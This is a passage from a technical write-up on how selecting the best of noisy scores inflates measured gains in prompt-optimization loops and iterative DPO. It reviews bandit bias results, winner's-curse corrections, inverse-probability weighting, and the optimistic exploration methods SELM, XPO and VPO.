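Stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One rule applied a statistical test to the best candidate. With 16 items it accepted almost nothing, and on TREC it ended 7 points behind greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12 behind for the larger. Another rule chose the candidate on half of the selection set and checked it on the other half, and it finished 1.6 points behind on average. A Bayesian rule based on shrinkage and the pilot data finished 2.1 points behind on average. Chance could explain both of these average differences. The rules did improve isolated decisions on fresh data, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Over a whole run, however, accepting fewer changes also means missing real gains, and on TREC the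 first rewrites were mostly real gains.

Correcting the reported progress was easier than improving it. The total gain measured on the selection set was too high by an average of 10.8 points across 151 runs with 16 items, under all the acceptance rules. Shrinking each accepted gain by a factor estimated from the loop's own records reduced the average error to 0.7 points. But the correction was too strong on TREC and too weak on the other tasks, and average errors for greedy loops in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinking toward the average of the four candidates can't remove an error that all four share, and reusing the selection set builds up such an error. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

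Selection scores were also inflated when the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction. In the four runs originally planned, its scores on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. GEPA, a published prompt optimization method, showed a similar pattern with 16 validation items. Its validation score on Banking77 rose by 18.8 points, but the true gain was 1.2 points.

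These loops edit prompts instead of training weights by DPO, so they compute no implicit reward. Their selection errors come from scoring too few items against known correct answers. The 9 points of the first round and the 13 to 20 points at the end therefore don't measure how large the winner's curse is in preference training. The arithmetic still applies there, because it holds for any noisy score used to pick the best of several candidates. Preference training also needs to be evaluated with judgments that had no part in the selection. Enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 items worked well here because the answer keys were right. The corresponding step in DPO is to train the implicit reward on more labels, which leaves its systematic error unchanged.

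Lock-in is less likely to carry over. A standard round of iterative DPO has no incumbent that a new policy must outscore, so a lucky error doesn't make later policies harder to accept. But if the policy supplies its own labels, an overrated response becomes the winner of a training pair, and DPO makes it more probable relative to the loser. With a fixed reference, this increases its implicit reward advantage over the loser, so it is more likely to win again. With a moving reference, the implicit reward resets to zero, but the policy now generates that response more often relative to the loser, so it has more chances to win by luck again.

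## What happens to estimates when past estimates chose the data

In the calculations so far, someone collects the estimates and then picks the highest. In iterative DPO, the estimates also influence which responses and pairs get labeled next. Statisticians study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces several slot machines, or arms, and arm $k$ pays a random amount with an unknown average $\mu_k$. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees what it pays. Under adaptive sampling, the payouts so far influence which arm the player pulls next. The natural estimate of $\mu_k$ is the average of the payouts from arm $k$.

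### Why the averages come out too low and the winner too high

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under two conditions, an arm's average payout is never too high in expectation, and is too low whenever the arm's own payouts affect how often the player pulls it. The first condition is that a player who would pull an arm with a given average would also pull it if that average were higher and nothing else changed. The second is that when the player passes over an arm, its past payouts don't affect which other arm the player pulls. Greedy play, which always pulls the arm with the highest average so far, meets both conditions. So do epsilon-greedy play, which occasionally pulls an arm at random, and upper-confidence-bound methods, which favor arms with few pulls.

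The bias arises because lucky starts are corrected more often than unlucky ones. If an arm's first payouts are unusually high, the player pulls it again, and the new payouts tend to bring its average down toward its true mean. But if the first payouts are unusually low, the player stops pulling the arm, so its average stays low.

Two fair coins are enough to show this. Heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, so each coin's true average is 0.5. The player flips each coin once, then flips the coin with the higher score again, choosing at random if they are tied.

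| First flips (coin 1, coin 2) | Expected average of coin 1 | Expected average of coin 2 | Expected higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heads, heads | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four cases | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

When the third flip goes to the leading coin, the average for a coin chosen in advance, such as coin 1, is 0.4375 in expectation, below the true value of 0.5. Choosing the coin with the higher average after the flips gives 0.6875 in expectation. If the third flip went to a random coin instead, each coin's average would be correct in expectation, but the higher of the two would still average 0.75. Flipping the leader again therefore reduces the winner's overstatement by a quarter.

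Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that explains the downward bias. Let $N_k$ be the number of pulls of arm $k$ and $\hat\mu_k$ its average payout. Every pull pays $\mu_k$ in expectation, whatever led the player to make it, so the expected total payout $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k N_k]$ equals $\mu_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k]$. Rearranging gives

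$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}.$$

The average is too low when arms with high averages get more pulls. For either coin, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of flips is 1.5, which gives the bias of −0.0625. Although each flip is unbiased, the average is too low because dividing by the number of flips gives each flip less weight in a long run than in a short one, and coins that start well get longer runs.

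Shin and colleagues consider the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners, because its result covers only an arm and a time fixed in advance. They prove that choosing which arm to report after seeing the data, as with the better coin, pushes the estimate upward, as does stopping when the results look good. For example, someone who flips a fair coin until the first heads will report a share of heads of 0.693 on average. When adaptive sampling, stopping and choosing occur together, the net bias can have either sign. In a second paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), they add rewinding, in which an analyst returns to the point in the experiment where the results looked best. A developer who trains for ten rounds and reports the score of the best round does the same.

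More data removes these biases only if it comes from the arm being estimated. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average converges to the truth if the number of pulls of that arm grows without limit. They show that growth in the expected number of pulls is not enough, using the example of a player who pulls an arm once and abandons it forever if the payout is extreme in either direction. The expected number of pulls still grows without limit because the player usually stays, but in the games where the player leaves, the extreme average never changes. Nie and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in simulations with three arms and 500 rounds. Under greedy play, the best arm's average stayed too low because the player sometimes settled on a worse arm. Under an upper-confidence-bound method, the best arm's bias shrank toward zero, but the inferior arms stayed underestimated.

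### Why choosing the pairs need not distort the fit

Preference data rarely let us compute an average for each arm. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts chatbot leaderboards, where the same few models are compared repeatedly, with reward modeling, where a given response is typically compared with another only once. The estimate for a response therefore has to come from labels on other responses, through the network's shared parameters. So we need to ask how adaptive choice of data affects a fitted model.

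Let $c_i$ be the $i$th prompt together with its two responses, $\ell_i$ the label, and $H_{i-1}$ all the pairs and labels before it. A selection rule, or the policy that generates the responses, produces $c_i$ with probability $q_i(c_i \mid H_{i-1})$. A judge then returns the label with probability $P_r(\ell_i \mid c_i)$, which the Bradley-Terry model computes from the unknown reward $r$. The probability of the whole dataset is

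$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i(c_i \mid H_{i-1}) \;\times\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_r(\ell_i \mid c_i).$$

The first product can depend on the implicit reward in any way, because the implicit reward is a function of the earlier data. But the product doesn't contain the true reward $r$. When we take logarithms and look for the reward that makes the data most probable, the first product contributes only a constant, and the second is the ordinary preference likelihood that DPO maximizes. The best-fitting reward is therefore the same as if those pairs had been fixed in advance, and the developer doesn't need to know the selection rule to find it.

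The same holds for the expected loss. Suppose a judge prefers the first response of a chosen pair with true probability $p^*$. A model that predicts $p$ has expected log-likelihood

$$p^* \log p + (1-p^*)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = p^*$. This is true for every pair, including a pair that the rule chose because the model overrated one of its responses. This is why outside labels pull an exaggerated gap back toward zero, as in the earlier examples.

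This argument depends on three conditions. The label must depend only on the pair, so that it adds new outside information. The model must be able to express the true preferences. The chosen pairs must also cover the responses that matter, since comparing A with B and C with D doesn't show how A compares with C. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where these conditions hold. It uses a Bradley-Terry model in which past estimates determine which two items are compared and each item's score depends on the context, such as a prompt. The algorithm starts with epsilon-greedy choices to learn roughly how all the items rank, then compares the items that look best. The paper proves that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples despite the dependence between observations, so ordinary confidence intervals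 can be used. The items are a fixed set, such as several language models to be ranked, and the algorithm can compare them as often as needed.

### Where the argument fails

The two coins met all three conditions: each flip was fresh, the model of a coin was right, and the player flipped both. Yet the share of heads, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, averaged 0.4375. Factoring the likelihood shows that adaptive choice doesn't move its peak for a given dataset, but the peak can still be wrong on average in a small sample.

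In preference data, small samples can produce much larger errors. If a pair has one label and the model can set the pair's gap freely, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap goes to infinity. In practice, shared parameters and early stopping limit this, but each pair's estimate still depends on few labels. The direction of the error depends on the selection rule. Suppose the model usually ranks a pair correctly but misjudges the size of the gap. A rule that relabels the largest gaps will correct the exaggerated ones and leave the understated ones, so gaps will tend to end up too small, as the coins' averages did. A rule that relabels the smallest gaps, where the model is least certain, will tend to have the opposite effect, because it leaves the exaggerated gaps uncorrected.

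Coverage can fail even when the model has plenty of data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Connectivity is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still differ on the responses where the developer will use the reward. In a synthetic experiment, they skewed the losing responses toward very low or very high true scores. Both extremes reduced connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, which had higher connectivity to the test pairs than HH-RLHF, reached 78.4% accuracy, against 74.0% for HH-RLHF, although HH-RLHF produced larger reward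 gaps. A selection rule that always pairs the best-scoring response with the worst might reduce connectivity as the skewed losing responses did, though the experiment didn't test such a rule.

If the model can't express the true preferences, the choice of pairs changes what it learns even with unlimited labels. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss then finds the closest available approximation, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves the same for DPO and gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy treats them equally. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the log-probability of the first response relative to the third and lowers that of the second by the same amount. It therefore can't rank both of the better responses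 above the third. If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, the first wins 73% of the time, so training makes it more probable and makes the second response, the best of the three, less probable.

At the reference policy, each pair of responses pushes the parameter in proportion to the pair's number of labels and to how far its true preference lies from 50%, and training moves the parameter in the direction of the net push. If the other two pairs have equal numbers of labels, the reversal begins once the pair made up of the first and third responses has about 3.65 times as many labels as either of them. A rule that labels the pair with the largest implicit reward gap would avoid the reversal here. The gap between the first and second responses is always twice either of the others, so the rule would send that pair to the judge, whose labels would put the second response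 ahead. Other rules could cause the reversal, and no one could detect it from the labels.

Real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their Bradley-Terry scores implied. The researchers' explanation is that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Two responses sampled from one policy are often near-copies too, so the same departure may appear in the pairs that iterative DPO collects, although the study compared models, not individual responses. Pukdee and colleagues warn of a related case, in which someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

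In 1992, David MacKay dismissed the bias from selective labeling on the principle that only the likelihood matters for inference. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021), whose corrections appear below, replies that this principle is controversial and that the argument would assume a correctly specified model.

Developers break the argument in another way when they use the estimate to filter pairs that already have labels. Suppose a filter keeps a labeled pair with probability $a$ if the label agrees with the implicit reward and with probability $d$ if it disagrees. If the true odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response are $o$ to 1, the odds among the pairs that remain are $oa/d$ to 1. The fitted gap therefore shifts by

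$$\log (a/d).$$

When two responses are equally good, keeping every agreement and half the disagreements shifts the gap by 0.69, so the data seem to show a 67% preference. Dropping all the disagreements lets the gap grow without limit. If the rule uses the gap to choose pairs before anyone labels them, it keeps agreements and disagreements at the same rate ($a = d$), and the shift is zero. The filter can remove labeling mistakes, which sometimes account for many of the disagreements, but it also removes disagreements that arise because the estimate is wrong.

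Self-labels remove the true reward from the likelihood, because the judge's factor $P_r(\ell_i \mid c_i)$ becomes a function of the current estimate. If the policy samples each label from its own predicted probabilities, the expected loss is lowest at the current estimate, so training only adds noise around it. If the policy always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, training widens the gap between the two scores, as described earlier. More self-labels don't help in either case, because no factor in the likelihood depends on what people prefer. Mixing in original preference data, as Chen, Liu and colleagues do, restores some factors that depend on people's preferences, but only for the original pairs.

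### Correcting the estimate of the winner

Some corrections leave the data unchanged and adjust what an analyst concludes about the selected option. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) starts with JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for young people who had dropped out of high school. At one of its 13 sites, earnings over two years rose by more than \$6,500 per person. The government tried to copy that site's program at 12 other sites, where the measured effect was −\$1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the usual estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

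Their correction conditions on the selection event. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up cut off, because a lower value wouldn't have won. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed result would be the median of that truncated distribution. It is therefore equally likely to be too high or too low. For an observed value $x$, a runner-up $L$ and a standard error of 1, it is the solution $\mu$ of

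$$1-\Phi(x-\mu) = \tfrac12\big[1-\Phi(L-\mu)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. Solving this for several leads gives the following corrections.

| Lead over the runner-up, in standard errors | Downward correction, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.84 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. JOBSTART had a clear winner, and its corrected estimates differed from the original by at most \$3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failed replication. A narrow winner gets an enormous correction, because when the true mean is far below the cutoff, the estimates that pass it usually do so only narrowly.

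Conditional intervals can be too wide to use. Andrews and colleagues also selected neighborhoods in 50 American urban areas by their estimated effect on children's later incomes. The usual intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, and the conditional ones averaged 21.46. They recommend a hybrid method, which keeps the conditional estimate within a range that would be safe for all the options at once. Its guarantee holds on average over winners rather than for each particular winner. The hybrid intervals averaged 3.58 points wide, and the method reduced the estimated gain from 12.25 to 10.27 points. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) also calls the width of conditional intervals unreasonable.

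DPO pairs have a loser as well as a winner. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to options of any rank. In its simulations with noisy estimates for 50 urban areas, the highest-ranked areas looked better than they were and the lowest-ranked looked worse. The corrections were again unstable. Cleveland, ranked third with an estimate of 0.124, had a conditional estimate of −2.528 and a hybrid estimate of −0.284. A labeling batch selects many options at once, which adds the problem of making many inferences from the same data. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) addresses this case.

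Splitting the sample needs none of these calculations, but it makes the choice worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, using only half the data to choose a site lowered the true effect at the chosen site by \$514, or about 26%. The shrinkage described earlier avoids this loss but depends on the prior. In the neighborhood simulations, Bayesian intervals based on a normal prior contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the urban area.

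### Weighting the labels

Another approach corrects for the selection by giving each observation an inverse-probability weight. If the third flip goes to the leading coin with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2, an analyst can multiply the leader's payout by $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and the other coin's by $1/0.2 = 5$, counting zero for whichever coin the player didn't flip. The resulting third-flip estimate for each coin is right on average. This requires the player to choose at random, with known probabilities that give every option some chance. In the original example, the coin that was behind had no chance of a third flip, so no weight can replace the missing observation.

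An analyst can use the same weights to evaluate a new policy on outcomes collected under an old one. Each outcome's weight is the new policy's probability of taking the action that produced it, divided by the old policy's probability. Bastani and colleagues point out that when the two policies differ greatly, most of the data get little weight and the estimate becomes very noisy.

Farquhar and colleagues adapt weighting to active learning, in which a developer has a pool of $N$ unlabeled examples and chooses $M$ of them to label, one at a time and without repeats. Ordinary inverse-probability weights give a biased estimate here, because the choice at each step excludes the examples already labeled. Let $q_m$ be the probability with which the rule picked the $m$th example from those remaining. Farquhar and colleagues multiply the loss on that example by

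$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

The average of the weighted losses is then an unbiased estimate of the average loss for a fixed model, as long as every remaining example has a nonzero probability of being chosen at every step. Every weight is 1 if the rule chooses uniformly or if the developer labels the whole pool.

A rule that always labels the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps breaks the requirement that every pair have some chance of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities or sometimes picking uniformly at random. Suppose the developer with 10,000 pairs and 1,000 judgments makes each pick at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the largest remaining gap. About 100 labels will come from random picks, with weights between 9 and 10. The other 900 or so will have weights of at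 most 0.1. The random labels will therefore carry about 95% of the total weight, and the correction will nearly discard the labels the rule was designed to collect. A rule that favored large gaps less strongly would lose less, but it would also collect fewer of those labels.

Correcting the selection bias may not be worthwhile in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction improved linear regression, a model too simple to fit all the data. When they trained neural networks to classify small images, it made no difference or did slightly worse, even though it removed the bias and often reduced the variance of the loss estimate. They attribute this to two opposing errors. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes the estimated loss too high, while a flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes the estimate too low. Leaving the selection bias in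 place can therefore act as regularization.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation with networks that adapt their depth to the amount of data and so overfit less. If the explanation were right, the correction should have helped these networks, at least on the datasets where selection bias was the larger error, but it left test performance unchanged. The researchers suspect that the corrective weights add about as much variance as they remove bias, and they dispute that overfitting can cancel selection bias at all. Both studies support leaving the weights out when training flexible networks, although neither examined language models or preference data.

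### Using the corrections on language model responses

Conditioning on the selection event is impractical for the responses inside a training loop. It requires a standard error for each implicit reward, which a developer could estimate only by retraining the policy many times on resampled labels. It also requires a description of everything that led to the choice. In one round with four responses to a prompt, that description is just that one response scored highest. After several rounds, it also includes the earlier choices that shaped the policy that wrote the responses. Even a perfect correction would not reduce the systematic error discussed earlier.

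The conditional correction works better for choosing among finished models. Suppose a developer scores five checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline's. Each checkpoint answers its own 500 prompts, so the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If the best checkpoint leads by 2.2 points, the correction lowers its win rate by 0.7 points. If it leads by only 0.2 points, the correction is about 15 points, and the hybrid method or a fresh set of prompts would make more sense. Fresh prompts are easy to obtain here because the model can answer as many as the developer likes, and the only large cost is the new judgments.

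Weighting whole responses is difficult when they are long. A developer might want to evaluate a new policy using labels on the old policy's responses. The models compute the probabilities needed for the weights, but a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the response gets a weight of 52, and if it makes each 2% less likely, the weight is 0.018. A few responses will then dominate the average. Many systems also never sample the least likely tokens, so the old policy could not have produced some responses that the new policy could write.

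Weights that correct for how pairs were chosen from a pool avoid this problem, because they depend only on the selection rule. Farquhar and colleagues find them most clearly useful in evaluation, where overfitting is not a concern. A developer could select pairs for a judge with known probabilities, favoring those where the implicit reward seems most likely to be wrong, and still get an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole pool. However, that estimate covers only the responses in the pool, which the policy wrote. If the policy has stopped producing some kind of answer, weighting cannot recover how a judge would have rated it.

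## Theory of exploring on purpose with an optimistic reward estimate

Weighting can correct for how often a judge saw each kind of answer, but it can't supply labels for answers the policy never writes. Deliberate optimism is meant to get those labels by raising the reward estimate where there is little evidence.

### Optimism and regret

Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. A greedy player who tries each machine once will abandon the second in the 40% of games where its first pull pays nothing, although it pays more on average. The usual measure of such losses is regret, which is the difference between the average payout of the best machine and that of the machine played, summed over all rounds. Here, regret grows by 0.1 in every round after the player abandons the second machine.

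An optimistic player ranks the arms by the highest average payout that the evidence still allows. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the observed average of arm $k$, and let $w_k$ be wide enough that the true average $\mu_k$ lies within $w_k$ of it. The player pulls the arm with the largest $U_k = \hat\mu_k + w_k$. If $b$ is the best arm and the player pulls $k$, then

$$\mu_b \le U_b \le U_k \le \mu_k + 2w_k.$$

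The round's regret, $\mu_b - \mu_k$, is therefore at most $U_k - \mu_k$, the amount by which the player overestimates the chosen arm. This player suffers from the winner's curse in every round, but each pull yields another payout, which narrows $w_k$. If $w_k$ shrinks as $c/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ pulls, the total regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms is at most about $4c\sqrt{KT}$. The average regret per round falls toward zero, and its bound halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

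The argument holds only if the payouts come from outside the player's own estimate. If the player recorded the current estimate as the payout, the interval would narrow around a wrong value and the overestimate would stay.

For language models, regret compares policies instead of arms. With $J$ the KL-regularized objective under the true reward, $\pi^*$ its optimal policy and $\pi_t$ the policy in round $t$,

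$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

Ordinary online DPO explores only through the randomness of its sampling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can fail even with just two possible responses. For some reference policies, online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. The failure occurs because the reference gives the better response so little probability that the policy never samples it, and so it is never labeled.

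### Reducing optimism to one extra term

Nobody has a practical way to compute $w_k$ for every response a language model could write. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for neural networks. An older approach, which the paper traces to Kumar and Becker's 1982 paper on adaptive control, avoids intervals. Many reward functions fit the labels about equally well, and this approach picks the one under which the best attainable reward is highest.

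Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, apply this idea to DPO and call the method SELM. In its simplest form, it chooses the reward $r$ that maximizes

$$\alpha \max_y r(x,y) - \mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labeled pairs and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The loss keeps the reward close to the labels, and the bonus raises its peak wherever the labels allow.

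This version has a flaw, because adding 100 to every reward raises the bonus by $100\alpha$ without changing any predicted preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the best attainable reward relative to the average reward of responses from the reference policy. They also include the usual KL penalty. The bonus becomes

$$B(r) = \max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

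The inner maximization is the one that DPO solves. Its solution is the tilted reference $\pi_r$, and the maximum of the first and last terms is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting $r = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ into the middle term cancels $\log Z(x)$ and leaves

$$B(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

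With the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, and without the part that doesn't depend on $\theta$, SELM minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

The extra term lowers the log-probability of typical reference responses. DPO already tends to do this, and SELM adds a direct incentive to lower it further.

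To see where the probability goes, suppose the policy assigns each response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Differentiating $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ with respect to the score of response $y$ gives

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The bonus thus pushes up responses that training has already made more likely and pushes down those it has made less likely. In the running example, where training raised response A from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered B from 0.04 to 0.02, the push is +0.04 for A and −0.02 for B. A response whose probability hasn't changed gets no push, even if no judge has ever seen it. The bonus therefore amplifies the current implicit reward regardless of how much evidence supports it. Zhang and colleagues also describe the effect as a bias toward responses with high implicit reward, and consider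 it an improvement on DPO's tendency to favor unseen responses indiscriminately.

The formula also sets no limit on the bonus. If the reference can produce a response that no label involves, the policy can keep making that response less likely, which keeps raising the bonus without worsening the fit to the labels. The theoretical analyses prevent this by bounding the rewards. In practice, a small $\alpha$ and a short training run have to limit the bonus.

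### SELM in practice

Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, into three parts and used one in each round. For every prompt, the model from the previous round wrote one new response. PairRM, a separate ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared it with the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three became the training pair. They then trained the model on the DPO loss plus the extra term, and the trained model became the reference for the next round. They computed the extra term on the new response, so the term pushed down that response's probability even when PairRM had ranked it best.

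They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from Zephyr-7B-SFT, which first went through one round of ordinary DPO. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same data and ranker. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a strong model.

| Model and method | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
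| Zephyr, iterative DPO | 15.41 | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 15.41 | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Llama, iterative DPO | 22.92 | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama, SELM | 22.92 | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |

SELM raised Zephyr-7B-SFT's score by 16.24 points, from 8.01, and Llama's by 11.75. But 7.40 of the Zephyr points came from the ordinary DPO round, and iterative DPO also achieved most of the rest. SELM led iterative DPO only in the third round, finishing 2.06 points ahead on Zephyr and 1.50 ahead on Llama. In direct comparisons between the final models, SELM won 53.6% of the time on Zephyr and 51.8% on Llama. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, it led by 0.15 and 0.07.

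The benefit also depended on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the Zephyr model behaved much like iterative DPO, while too large a value made SELM less effective. SELM's samples had higher average implicit rewards than DPO's, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a sign of active exploration. If they scored each model's samples with that model's own implicit reward, the average equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a higher value means only that SELM moved further from its reference. PairRM's scores are better evidence because they come from outside the policy, and greater optimism shifted the second-round model's answers toward higher PairRM scores.

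### XPO and VPO

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds the same term to DPO, but has the judge compare one response from the current policy with one from the reference, whereas online DPO draws both from the current policy. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can keep the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference covers the good responses well.

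They prove that the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most an amount that grows, apart from smaller factors, as

$$e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single distribution of responses, chosen with hindsight, could cover everything those policies might write. With only two possible responses, it is at most 2. The bound doesn't contain $e^{1/\beta}$, so XPO avoids the problem that online DPO has. But the bound requires an exact solution to a difficult optimization problem in every round, and its factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ rises from about 7 at $R_{\max}=1$ to about 22,000 at $R_{\max}=5$. The guarantee for SELM also contains an exponential factor, but the exponent depends on how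 large the log-ratio between policy and reference can get, not on the range of the true reward. This guarantee applies to an algorithm closer to XPO than to the one Zhang and colleagues ran.

VPO, the method of Cen and colleagues, replaces the reference in the bonus with any fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. This policy sets the zero point of the reward scale, since the method considers only rewards that average zero over its responses. For a dataset of labeled pairs, VPO minimizes

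$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \pm \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The sign is plus when new labels will arrive (online), which pushes the policy away from the calibration responses, as in SELM. When no new labels will arrive (offline), the sign is minus and the policy is pulled toward those responses, because a reward function with a high attainable value is then more likely to be wrong and no later labels will be available to correct it. Cen and colleagues show that the offline version amounts to choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable reward still compatible with the data. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, the minus sign adds ordinary training on those responses.

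By the same reasoning, a loop in which the policy labels its own responses should use the minus sign even though its dataset keeps growing, because the new labels contain no outside information.

The experiments support the offline sign more clearly than the online one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Cen and colleagues trained three models on a fixed set of 3,357 pairs. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held up. Online, they trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize forum posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. VPO won 45% of direct comparisons with online DPO, lost 41% and tied the rest. They also repeated the Zephyr experiment, and VPO reached 22.53% on AlpacaEval 2.0, only 0.34 points above the iterative DPO result in the table.

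### Comparing the wrong responses

VPO's guarantee bounds the total regret over $T$ rounds by a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret approaches zero as $T$ grows. But the multiple includes the factor $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ bounds the size of the reward parameters. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 163,000, and the bound on average regret doesn't fall below 1 until roughly 26 billion rounds, even when every other factor is as small as it can be.

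*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that VPO can take exponentially long. Its example has one prompt and three responses, one good with a true reward of 1 and two poor with true rewards of 0. The reference policy and the initial policy assign all three the same probability. Rewards can range from 0 to $r_{\max}$, and the calibration policy gives the good response a probability of more than half.

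In the first round, the policy draws two responses, and with probability 4/9 neither is the good one. The judge's label then concerns only the difference between the poor responses. The bonus compares the best attainable reward with the calibration policy's average, which depends mostly on the good response. VPO therefore gets the largest bonus by setting the good response's reward to 0 and the better-looking poor response's reward to $r_{\max}$. This is consistent with every label so far. The next policy gives the good response a probability of at most $1/(2+e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$, so it will probably draw two poor responses again, and the same thing will happen in the following round.

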